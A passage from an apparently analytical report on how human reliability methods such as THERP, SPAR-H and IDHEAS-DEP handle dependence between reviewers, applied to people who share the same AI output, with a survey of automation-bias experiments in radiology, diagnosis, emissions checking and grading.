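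When the faulty equipment indicates that the first setpoint needs changing, the technician changes it. When it indicates that the second needs changing too, the technician becomes suspicious 90% of the time and finds the fault. A technician who is still not suspicious will change the third as well. The probability that all three setpoints end up wrong is 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or one in a thousand. The 90% was a judgement about how people would react to a second surprise, and Swain and Guttmann trusted it more than any of the five levels.

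They then refined the example by assuming that half of the faulty setups call for small changes and half for large ones. Small changes look normal, so the technician reacts as before. A large change makes the technician suspicious 90% of the time at the first setpoint. If it doesn't, it does so 99% of the time at the second, so only one in a thousand of these faults gets through. The combined probability that all three setpoints end up wrong is about 1 in 2,000, and small, plausible changes account for about 99% of it. The pattern is the same when reviewers share an AI whose errors vary in how convincing they are, except that in this example one person makes all the mistakes.

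### Figures for a checker

The draft's chapter on dependence deals mainly with tasks performed by one person, but Swain and Guttmann also discuss a worker, A, whose work B checks. Ideally, analysts would know how often A errs, and how often B errs after A has made a mistake and after A has not. Usually they have figures only for A. If B is about as accurate as A at the same task, Swain and Guttmann suggest giving B the same error probability and adjusting it for dependence. They call zero dependence between A and B "most unusual". Complete dependence is less unusual, but they thought it unlikely when one person checks another's work. Dependence usually lies somewhere between these extremes.

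Elsewhere, the draft uses assumed figures for checkers to show how to calculate how long equipment is out of service. A technician tests a backup diesel generator every Monday and has a 1% chance of forgetting to put it back in service. An inspector looks at it immediately afterwards and has a 10% chance of not noticing the error, so it gets past both people in one test out of a thousand. If the inspector's error rate when working alone were also 1%, a 10% miss rate would fall between low and moderate dependence. The assumed chance of missing the error in a special check four days later is 5%.

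In another example, someone may leave the main valve of an emergency water supply in the wrong position after a quarterly test. The chances of making the error and of missing it at the immediate inspection are again 1% and 10%. Two later checkers, one each month, then each have a 5% chance of missing the problem. Swain and Guttmann multiply these chances as if the two checks were independent, so both checks fail 0.25% of the time. At high dependence, the second checker would miss 52.5% of what the first had missed, and both checks would fail 2.6% of the time. The choice has little effect on the final answer in this example, because most of the supply's expected time out of action falls in the month before the first monthly check.

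Dependence between checkers would matter much more for a decision that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a drug or reporting a scan. Suppose a worker errs 1% of the time and each of two checkers, working independently, misses 10% of the errors that reach them. Then an error gets past all three people in 1 of every 10,000 decisions. The rate rises to 2.3 in 10,000 with moderate dependence between the checkers and 5.5 in 10,000 with high dependence. At high dependence, the second checker stops fewer than half of the errors that reach them.

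### Placing a shared AI output on the scale

In the earlier example, two radiologists who shared an AI tool each missed 4.9% of bleeds, and the second missed 37.5% of those the first had missed. With *p* at 0.049, THERP gives a conditional error probability of 18.5% for moderate dependence and 52.5% for high dependence, so the example lies between the two. Its weight *w* would be 0.34. When two people have the same overall error probability and the analyst uses it as *p*, *w* is also the correlation coefficient between their errors.

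An analyst limited to five levels would have to round this up or down. Both radiologists would miss 0.91% of bleeds under moderate dependence and 2.57% under high dependence, compared with 1.84% in the shared-input model. Two independent radiologists without the tool would both miss 1%, so an analyst who chose "moderate" would conclude that the tool slightly improved the double check, while one who chose "high" would conclude that it made the check far worse. The rule of taking the higher level when in doubt leads to the correct conclusion that the tool made the check worse, but it overstates the joint misses by about 40%.

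The equations also require the actions to have an order, which is natural for an operator followed by an inspector but not for two radiologists who read the same scan separately. The order makes no difference if the two are equally accurate. Suppose, though, that one misses 10% of bleeds and the other 1%, with high dependence. Putting the less accurate radiologist first gives a joint miss rate of 5.05%, and putting the more accurate one first gives 0.55%. If 10% and 1% are the radiologists' overall miss rates, 5.05% is impossible, because the bleeds they both miss cannot exceed the 1% that the more accurate one misses.

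The higher figure can make sense in a control room, where failing the first task may make the next one harder or leave the operator extremely anxious. The second task's overall error rate then rises above *p*. Reading a scan separately from a colleague has no such effect. When two tasks are completely dependent and their order is unknown, Swain and Guttmann average the separate error probabilities. In this example the average would be 5.5%, which is impossible for the same reason.

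With three or more tasks, they let only the task immediately before affect the next one. They admitted that this was not entirely valid, but thought the basic error probabilities too uncertain to justify anything finer. When reviewers share an AI output, a third radiologist in the earlier example would miss about 59% of the bleeds that both colleagues had missed, because after two misses the tool has almost certainly failed. THERP would keep the figure at the level chosen for the second radiologist, so it would overestimate how much each additional reviewer helps.

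Swain and Guttmann left out negative dependence, such as the extra care a person may take after a mistake, because they thought it was relatively rare in nuclear plants, where people usually cooperate. The lowest level an analyst can choose is therefore zero dependence, which treats the errors as independent. The equations cannot describe the two radiologists whose different AI tools never missed the same bleed, because the radiologists' joint error rate was lower than independence would give.

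## Later estimation methods and the data behind their numbers

THERP gives analysts five levels of dependence but few rules for choosing among them. Two later methods from the US nuclear industry make the choice less subjective. With SPAR-H, the analyst looks up the level from a few observable features of the two tasks, while with IDHEAS-DEP, they work out how the first failure would make the second more likely. Both methods were designed to analyze errors by reactor operators, and neither deals well with two people who look at the same AI output.

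### SPAR-H: a level from four features

Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (2005), in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, kept THERP's levels and equations. The analyst begins with a standard error probability, 0.001 for carrying out an action, and multiplies it to allow for performance shaping factors such as stress, complexity and the time available. To adjust for an earlier failure, the analyst records whether the same crew performs both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether any additional cues, such as a new alarm, appear before the second task. A table converts the answers into a level:

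| Crew and location | Close in time | Not close in time |
|---|---|---|
| Same crew, same location | Complete | High (moderate with additional cues) |
| Same crew, different location | High | Moderate (low with additional cues) |
| Different crew, any location | Moderate | Low |

When the crews differ, additional cues make no difference to the level.

Whaley and Kelly wanted analysts to use this table less often. SPAR-H deals with "human failure events", each of which groups many of the small steps used in THERP into one failure. For these events, Whaley and Kelly treat independence as normal and expect the analyst to justify dependence, which reverses THERP's rule. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H*, a conference paper on the same method, also starts from the premise that dependence should seldom apply.

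Before using the table, the analyst looks for a compelling reason why the second task would depend on the first. Whaley and Kelly say the reason is usually a misunderstanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next. Operators who misdiagnose the situation are more likely to err again unless new information makes them reconsider, while those who understand it but press the wrong button are not.

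They illustrate this with an incident at a reactor that was shut down. A relief valve stuck open, and the coolant level fell by about 15 inches before operators isolated the leak. In the worst sequence that risk analysts considered, operators would fail to notice the leak and then fail to inject water in the 70 minutes available. Whaley and Kelly set the dependence between the two failures at zero because the falling level would eventually disrupt the pumps and set off alarms, which they judged enough to make the operators recognise the leak.

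Even if there is a compelling reason, the analyst must check that the performance shaping factors do not already cover it. If time pressure has already raised the error probability of both tasks, a further adjustment would count time pressure twice. The analyst chooses a level only after this check, and Whaley and Kelly advise departing from the table where the situation justifies it.

SPAR-H also has a rule for a series of checkers. Dependence must be at least moderate for the third error and at least high for the fourth. Whaley and Kelly restrict the rule to checkers who stand at the operator's shoulder as part of a recovery, and only where the relationship between them matters, such as when the checker knows and trusts the operator and doesn't fill in a form. The rule therefore doesn't automatically apply when an organisation adds more reviewers.

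### IDHEAS-DEP: how one failure affects the next

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) sets out a method intended mainly for staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analyst considers failures in pairs and assumes an order if the two happen in parallel. Both failures must normally belong to the same accident sequence, with no relevant successful action between them.

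The analyst first tests for complete dependence, in which the first failure makes the second certain. It applies if both tasks use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure is the likely cause of the first failure, and nobody has a chance to correct the problem before the second task. Otherwise, the analyst asks whether the tasks share a function or system, personnel, a location or a procedure, and whether they are close in time. If every answer is no, the failures are independent.

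For each yes, the analyst goes through specific ways in which the first failure could make the second task harder and discards any that do not apply. Each one that remains receives a low, medium or high value. An analyst who lacks the information to choose must use the high value. These are some of the main entries:

| What the tasks share | Possible effect of the first failure | Low | Medium | High |
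|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function or system | People misunderstand the situation | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Function or system | Information is harder to interpret or trust | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Timing | People miss or forget the second cue | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Personnel | A wrong interpretation or groupthink persists | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Location | Working conditions get worse | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
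| Procedure | People misread the procedure | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

With *p* as the second task's own error probability and *d₁*, *d₂* and so on as the chosen values, the combined estimate is:

P(second fails, given that the first has failed) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

NRC staff have noted in a presentation that the method does not use THERP's five levels. Its arithmetic is still close to THERP's. With only one effect, the formula simplifies to d + (1 − d)p, which is THERP's formula with *d* as the weight. The low value for a misunderstanding, 0.05, equals THERP's weight for low dependence. Unlike THERP, the method requires the analyst to name an effect to justify each weight.

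For more detail, an analyst can add or worsen the performance shaping factors that the first failure would affect, then recalculate the second task's error probability with a companion method, IDHEAS-ECA.

At every stage, only the effects of the first failure count. Kichline and colleagues warn analysts not to include conditions that would have existed without that failure. The guidance is a research document, not a regulatory requirement. The NRC's Federal Register notice, *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), invited public comments on the guidance until 26 January 2026.

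### Minimum values for joint errors

If an analyst discards every possible effect, IDHEAS-DEP leaves the second error probability unchanged. Kichline and colleagues add that the failures may still be subject to a minimum joint human error probability, but do not explain how to apply one.

A minimum joint probability keeps analysts from getting implausibly small numbers when they multiply error probabilities together. If three people each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, all three err together one time in a million. An earlier NRC guide suggested that the joint probability should not go below about 1 in 100,000 without justification, because causes that analysts usually leave out, even a heart attack, could make several actions fail at once. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, report that later documents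 repeated the advice, sometimes with a minimum of 1 in a million, and that many analysts treated it as an absolute limit.

They accept that there are good reasons to set a minimum joint probability. Analysts handle dependence with varying skill, and a badly calculated joint probability can be so low that the software drops an important accident sequence. But a minimum can also make the analysis count the same cause twice. Suppose two accident sequences begin with the same event and differ only in the last of three human failures. If each gets the minimum of 1 in 100,000, together they contribute 2 in 100,000. But if the minimum is there because a crew member might have a heart attack, the same heart attack would cause both sequences, so the correct total is 1 in 100,000.

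A uniform limit can also make a sequence with five chances of recovery look no safer than one with two, and it doesn't help the plant identify what to improve. Presley and colleagues therefore propose leaving the limit out of the main estimate and applying it in a separate test. If applying the limit changes the decision, analysts would examine the affected sequences in detail. Presley and colleagues also note that neither 1 in 100,000 nor 1 in a million has a particular technical basis as a limit.

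More recently, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) presented a method that models dependence from known causes separately and reserves the joint minimum for unknown ones. Under this method, a shared AI output would count as a known cause. Shared outputs also cause joint errors far more often than these minimums allow for. In the earlier example, five reviewers who shared an AI all erred on 0.39% of cases, 390 times the minimum of 1 in 100,000.

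### Rating two reviewers who see the same AI score

There appears to be no published human reliability analysis of people reviewing a shared AI output, so any rating has to use rules written for other tasks. Suppose the two radiologists from the earlier examples work in separate offices and never see each other's reports. Both see the scan and the same AI score, which is the tool's probability that the scan shows a bleed. The score is misleadingly low for 5% of bleeds. As before, each radiologist misses 60% of those bleeds and 2% of the others, or 4.9% overall. The analyst knows only this overall rate.

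In SPAR-H, the analyst first looks for a compelling reason for dependence. Whaley and Kelly list misleading feedback as one such reason, and a wrong AI score resembles it. But they meant a mistaken view that carries over from one failure to the next, and here each radiologist forms the mistaken view separately. A strict analyst would therefore assign zero dependence and stop there.

A more lenient analyst would go on to use the table. If the radiologists count as different crews, dependence is moderate when they read the scan close together in time and low when they don't. If they count as one crew because they belong to the same department, dependence is high when the readings are close in time. Treating them as different crews seems more natural, but the table would then give the same level of dependence even if the second radiologist had no AI.

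In IDHEAS-DEP, the two tasks share a function because both radiologists are looking for a bleed. But the first radiologist's miss doesn't change what the second one sees. The score was wrong before either of them opened the scan, and the method excludes conditions that already existed. The analyst therefore has to discard every effect and leave the second radiologist's error probability at 4.9%.

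An analyst who thought this unreasonable could stretch the method in two ways. If the analyst treats the wrong score as misleading the second radiologist about the case, the high value of 0.3 applies. If the analyst treats it as a faulty shared procedure with no opportunity to correct it, dependence is complete.

| Method and interpretation | Second misses, given that the first has missed | Both miss |
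|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H, no compelling reason | 4.9% | 0.24% |
| SPAR-H, different crews, not close in time | 9.7% | 0.47% |
| SPAR-H, different crews, close in time | 18.5% | 0.91% |
| SPAR-H, same crew, close in time | 52.5% | 2.57% |
| IDHEAS-DEP as written | 4.9% | 0.24% |
| IDHEAS-DEP, score as a source of misunderstanding | 33.4% | 1.64% |
| IDHEAS-DEP, score as a faulty procedure | 100% | 4.9% |
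| Shared-input model | 37.5% | 1.84% |

The estimates of how often both radiologists miss a bleed differ by a factor of 20. Some are below the 1% rate for two independent radiologists without the tool and others are above it, so whether the tool appears to help or harm the double check depends on the analyst's interpretation.

The 33.4% is close to the model's result only by coincidence. Kichline and colleagues derived the 0.3 from their method for control-room tasks, and the value would be the same if the AI were much better or much worse. To use it here, the analyst also has to ignore their rule about existing conditions. The faulty-procedure reading is further from the method's purpose, because a procedure gives instructions, whereas a score is evidence that a radiologist can compare with the scan. In this example, each radiologist catches 40% of the bleeds that the AI scores wrongly.

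### Shared conditions instead of a chain of errors

Both methods go wrong here because they have analysts look for ways the first failure influenced the second. Boring (2015), in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, argues against this "error begets error" view and attributes dependence to performance shaping factors that affect both tasks. For example, a crew under severe stress may fail at two tasks without the first failure causing the second.

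THERP's handbook already distinguished direct dependence, in which the outcome of one task influences the next, from indirect dependence, in which something else influences both. Boring proposes to model only the indirect kind, in computer simulations that follow an accident from moment to moment. Stress, for example, would build up gradually and linger after its cause had gone, so it could raise the probability of error in a later task even if the crew had succeeded at the earlier one.

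A wrong AI output fits the definition of a performance shaping factor because it raises each reviewer's error probability, in the example from 2% to 60%. The order in which the reviewers look doesn't matter. If the first radiologist spots the bleed, that doesn't help the second, who still sees the same low score. In SPAR-H and IDHEAS-DEP, by contrast, a relevant success between two failures can break the dependence.

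To account for a shared factor correctly, however, the analyst has to treat cases with the factor separately from cases without it, as the shared-input model does. Multiplying the radiologists' average error probabilities would give 0.24% instead of 1.84%. Whaley and Kelly's advice not to adjust for dependence that the performance shaping factors already cover is therefore safe only if the analyst treats the two groups separately. Boring notes that an appendix to the THERP handbook, which he credits to Easterling, has equations for indirect dependence, but most analysts use the five levels.

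Boring offers a framework but no data or finished formula. Analysts who adopted it and ignored direct dependence would also miss a real problem in some reviews. For example, a senior radiologist who reads the junior's report before the scan may repeat the junior's mistake even if neither uses an AI.

### What THERP's scale leaves out

Another criticism is that THERP's scale allows impossible results, as it did for two radiologists with unequal error rates. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) gives an example in which the first event has a probability of 70% and the second 4%. The two can occur together at most 4% of the time, so the probability of the second given the first is at most 5.7%. Under complete dependence, THERP would set that probability at 100%.

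Their own comparison is slightly muddled because it sets THERP's range for both events occurring, 2.8% to 70%, beside the possible range for the second event given the first, 0% to 5.7%. The possible range for both events occurring is 0% to 4%. THERP's range extends far above that too, so their objection stands wherever *p* is the second task's overall error rate.

Herberger and Boring also object that THERP leaves out negative dependence. They propose a scale that runs from the lowest possible conditional probability to the highest, with independence in between. High positive dependence is halfway between independence and the maximum, intermediate is halfway between independence and high, and low is halfway between independence and intermediate. The negative levels divide the range between independence and the minimum in the same way.

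For the two radiologists who miss 10% and 1% of bleeds, THERP's high dependence level gave a joint miss rate of 5.05% or 0.55%, depending on who came first. The new scale gives 0.55% in either order. It can also describe negative dependence, as when radiologists use different AI tools that never miss the same bleed. In the earlier example, the second radiologist misses 3.2% of the bleeds the first one missed, compared with 4.9% if their errors were independent. The 3.2% rate falls between intermediate and high negative dependence.

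The spacing of the levels is still arbitrary. For two people with equal error rates, the weights for low, intermediate and high positive dependence are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. THERP uses 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 for its low, moderate and high levels. Herberger and Boring offer no data showing that halving the weight from one level to the next is better than THERP's spacing.

### Estimating the weights from experiments

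Yang and Park made a first attempt to replace THERP's assumed weights with measured ones. They used data from student operators on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, a simplified reactor simulator developed in South Korea. The wider data set also covers 36 professional operators, but they rarely made errors on such a simple system. Yang and Park analysed one scenario, in which the participant raises reactor power from 2% to 50%, and selected 11 important actions from its procedure.

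For each pair of actions, they took the students who failed the first and calculated what share of them also failed the second. Rearranging THERP's general formula then gives the weight:

w = (share who also failed the second − p) / (1 − p)

For *p*, the second action's own error probability, they used SPAR-H's standard figure of 0.001. Their eight example pairs have weights from about 20% to 100%, with two at 100%. All are above THERP's 14.3% for moderate dependence.

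These estimates are based on very few errors. Each pair had data from 12 to 16 students, and no more than five of them failed the first action. One of the 100% figures comes from a single student who failed both actions. In the pair with the lowest weight, one of the five students who failed the first action also failed the second. A 95% confidence interval for that proportion is about 0.5% to 72%, which includes THERP's low, moderate and high levels.

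The choice of *p* probably inflates the weights as well. In one pair, about 53% of the students who failed the first action also failed the second, and Yang and Park put the weight at 53%. But about a third of all students failed the second action, and using that rate as *p* lowers the weight to 30%. Yang and Park did not use the observed rates because dependence on earlier actions might already have raised them. That concern is fair, but their value of 0.001 is very low for students who often failed. The estimates also cannot separate the effect of a first error from differences in skill, because a weak student is more likely to fail both actions even if the first failure has no effect on the second.

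Yang and Park then used regression to look for features that predict the weight. The weight was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions involved different areas of the display, 40 points lower when they were different types of task, and 22 points lower when the errors were of different types. It was 28 points higher when the actions required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and acting on the diagnosis are parts of one continuous task. Having both actions on the same page of the procedure made no significant difference. The six features they tested accounted for just over a third of the variation in the weight.

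Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and do not propose new values for the five levels. They are collecting more data and want to find out whether analysts need all five. Their method needs only counts of single and joint failures, so researchers could apply it to two reviewers. But in this experiment the same student performed both actions in every pair, so the weights do not measure how often one person repeats another's mistake.

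## Experiments on single reviewers given wrong AI output

Researchers estimate *a* and *b*, a reviewer's error probabilities when the AI is wrong and when it is right, by giving people cases with known answers, making some of the AI's outputs wrong, and counting the reviewers' mistakes. Most of these experiments test one reviewer at a time. A high *a* may only reflect hard cases, so researchers also need the error rate of unaided reviewers on the same cases, which several of the experiments lack.

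### Cancers that the software missed

The researchers who had modelled mammogram reading with invented numbers had this problem when they looked for real ones. In a British clinical trial, 50 readers had examined 180 cases with and without software that marks suspicious features. The software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond to a miss. For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore gave 20 of the trial's readers another 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and showed them the software's output for every case. According to the methods section, the software had missed 20 of these cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place, but the abstract gives the share as half.

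On average, the readers recalled only 52% of the patients with cancer for further tests, and did especially badly on the cancers the software had missed. Alberdi and colleagues could not tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they recruited 19 other readers to examine the same mammograms without the software. This group caught significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest where the software had failed.

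The researchers added the unaided group later, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. But better qualifications probably don't explain the unaided group's results, because only six of its 19 members were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 readers who had used the software.

In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the original trial. They found that the software slightly helped most readers with the easier cancers but made the most discerning readers worse at detecting the difficult ones.

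*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a newer eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the median reader missed 29% unaided and 61% with the AI. If we treat these medians as averages and assume that two readers err independently on such cases, they would both miss the same cancer about 8% of the time unaided and 37% of the time with the AI.

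### Two readers and one wrong suggestion

The effect of a wrong recommendation can be even larger. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each one, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

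When the suggestion was wrong, Sánchez reports, inexperienced readers chose the correct category only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Moderately experienced readers managed 24.8%, down from 81.3%, and very experienced readers 45.5%, down from 82.3%. Since every mammogram came with a suggestion, the higher figures presumably describe those for which the suggestion was right. They would then give *b*, and the lower ones give *a*. The last two columns extend the results to pairs of readers:

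| Readers' experience | Error rate, AI right (*b*) | Error rate, AI wrong (*a*) | Both err when AI is wrong, if independent | Highest possible rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% | 64% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% | 57% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% | 30% | 54.5% |

The 64% and 30% are the squares of 80.2% and 54.5%. They assume conditional independence, which would hold if all 12 wrong suggestions were equally convincing, but that is unlikely. Suppose six of them fool 90% of very experienced readers and the other six fool 19%. The average is still 54.5%, but two readers would both err on 42% of these mammograms instead of 30%, because a suggestion that fools the first reader is probably one of the convincing ones, which are likely to fool the second reader too. If some wrong suggestions fooled everybody and the rest fooled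 nobody, the pair would do no better than one reader, as in the last column.

Two readers can also both be wrong but choose different categories, and their disagreement may alert somebody to the error. The shared AI suggestion makes such disagreement less likely because it draws both towards the same wrong category.

The AI gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 mammograms, far more than a system in clinical use would, so these figures don't estimate how often pairs of readers err in a clinic. At that rate, two inexperienced readers would both err on about 22% of mammograms. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and *a* and *b* stayed the same, they would both err on about 7%. More than half of those joint errors would occur on mammograms for which the AI was right, because inexperienced readers get a fifth of those wrong. But *a* might rise if the AI were seldom wrong, as Strigini and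 colleagues warned.

### Doctors with wrong advice from a language model

Case difficulty is less of a problem if the experimenters insert errors into sound advice. Qazi and colleagues did this in a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in their preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. Both groups had the same cases, so any difference between them should come from the advice.

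Three assessors who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. The average score was 84.9% in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group given some wrong advice. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The 76.1% understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because doctors in that group received correct advice on half their cases. If they did as well as the other doctors on those three cases, they were right only about 62% of the time on the other three. That implies an *a* of about 38% and a *b* of 9.5%. The preprint's adjusted difference between the groups is 18.3 percentage points, which would put *a* nearer 46%. If *a* is 38% and errors are otherwise independent, two doctors would both choose a wrong diagnosis in about 15% of cases with wrong advice and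 0.9% of cases with correct advice.

These estimates include doctors who never looked at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted it, so *a* was probably higher among those who did. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it compares wrong advice only with correct advice.

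A later preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that *a* depends on how the advice is presented. In that trial, 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong for three of them. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a reliability score and a coloured traffic light based on ratings by three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points). But if an organisation showed every reviewer the same traffic light, a wrong green light would be another shared error.

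### Errors that are easy or hard to spot

How much *a* varies from one AI error to another matters greatly for pairs of reviewers, and a large online experiment gives some idea of the range. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw the same ten tables and accepted or rejected one figure for each. The researchers had written the figures themselves and based the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of task. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

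People caught 82% of errors in which two digits were mixed up or a number was otherwise miswritten, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of numbers that were in the right place and broke a rule for what counts as a company's emissions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Suppose an AI made all four kinds of error (misspelled, wrong year, wrong category, against the rules) equally often. At the catch rates Beck and colleagues measured, one reviewer would miss about 33% of the errors, and two would both miss about 15%, compared with 11% if every kind were equally hard to spot. The second reviewer would miss 46% of the errors the first had missed, and more than three-quarters of the errors both missed would be figures that broke the rules.

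People did even worse on one figure that was correct. To see that it was correct, they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% handled it correctly. Two people picked at random would both get it wrong about 62% of the time, even though the AI was right and they had never been in contact. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they could not measure how much the suggestions contributed to the missed errors. The poor result on this correct figure makes it likely that many people didn't understand the rules.

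Participants in the experiment who had to type in the right number after rejecting a figure accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who didn't have to enter a correction. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

### The same wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a much easier task. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list stating which of its five parts were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was too harsh for teachers whose exercise had four correct parts and deserved an 8, and too generous for the rest, whose exercise had one correct part and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a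 colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system, then asked them all to give their own mark.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. With the harsh proposal, teachers' final marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark when they thought the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 points when they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.2 points, or about 14%, and Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location. With the generous proposal, the average distance from the fair mark was 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, and the difference was not significant.

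Teachers therefore left much of the error in place, whether they thought an AI or a colleague had made it. Every teacher saw a proposed mark, so the experiment does not show how much of the remaining error the proposal caused. But two teachers who start from a colleague's wrong mark may be almost as likely to repeat it as two who start from an AI's. Sánchez cites a similar result for physicians. The same wrong advice harmed their diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

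The average distance from the fair mark does not determine *a*. An average of 1.5 points could mean that half of the teachers left the 5 unchanged and half corrected it fully, in which case a second teacher would often catch what the first had missed. It could also mean that every teacher moved the mark halfway, in which case no number of independent second opinions would produce the fair mark.

The explanation for the difference between harsh and generous marks is also uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers believing that a harsh AI is more able than a harsh colleague, yet they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both situations. They collected these ratings after the teachers had chosen their marks, which makes cause and effect harder to establish.

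### Who resists a wrong output

Some reviewers are much harder to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system's marks and once without. On half the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm.

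The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at these spots in 63.3% of their readings without the AI, but in only 23.3% with it. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the false findings with the AI, up from 9 without it. The three moderately experienced readers were certain in 60% of their readings without the AI and 46.7% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The three very experienced readers were certain in 63.3% of their readings both with and without the AI.

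Even without the AI, the readers had some doubt about more than a third of these spots. The features that led the software to err also made the readers unsure, so some of the doubt in the AI-assisted readings came from the difficulty of the cases.

The AI also raised the inexperienced readers' detection rate for real aneurysms from 69% to 100%. With the AI, a pair of them would therefore have missed fewer aneurysms together but agreed more often on a false one. Kim and colleagues did not study aneurysms that the AI had missed. Such misses could be particularly dangerous because many of the readers trusted the software to find nearly everything.

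The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted the AI less well, although they did better than their juniors. The kind of output may matter, because an aneurysm reader can inspect the marked spot, while a suggested BI-RADS category gives the reader nothing specific to check. The aneurysm result also comes from only 30 pairs of readings, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Two of the radiologists said that in practice they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so radiologists who resist the AI in a study may not overrule it at work.

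Scepticism also seems to help. 1,230 of the participants completed a survey of their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the emissions task. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more of the wrong figures and rejected more of the correct ones, but were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

The Greek teachers rated the AI below a colleague on fairness and ability but still corrected its harsh marks less. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. This need not conflict with Beck and colleagues' result, because they compared sceptical people with less sceptical ones, whereas the finding about teachers compares their average opinion of AI with their average behaviour. Among the teachers,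 the AI label had a clear effect on the correction of harsh marks for those confident with technology and almost none for the rest. That pattern is compatible with the result for sceptics, although the differences between groups of teachers are uncertain.

Warning reviewers about AI errors is less effective than finding reviewers who are already hard to mislead. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had participants sort images of fictitious tissue samples into healthy and diseased, with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about some of them. The warning reduced participants' errors, but those who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than those who worked alone. Reviewers can know that the AI makes mistakes without knowing which outputs are wrong. In one of the experiments, 93% of warned participants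 said they had noticed the AI's errors, as did 81.6% of unwarned participants.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants kept making the AI's mistakes after it stopped helping them. Two reviewers who have used the same system for months could therefore share some of its errors even when working without it. The shared-input model does not cover this because it links reviewers only through the AI output they are currently reviewing.

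### Artificial errors and uncounted pairs

In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than an organisation would tolerate. It was wrong in half of the advice given to one group of Pakistani doctors, four of the seven emissions figures that counted, and every mark the Greek teachers saw. Such frequent errors could make *a* too low if people grow suspicious. The low stakes could make it too high, since nobody's health or grades depended on the answers. The evidence on suspicion is limited. Beck and colleagues gave some participants three correct AI figures at the start and others three wrong ones, and this had no meaningful effect on how people handled the next seven.

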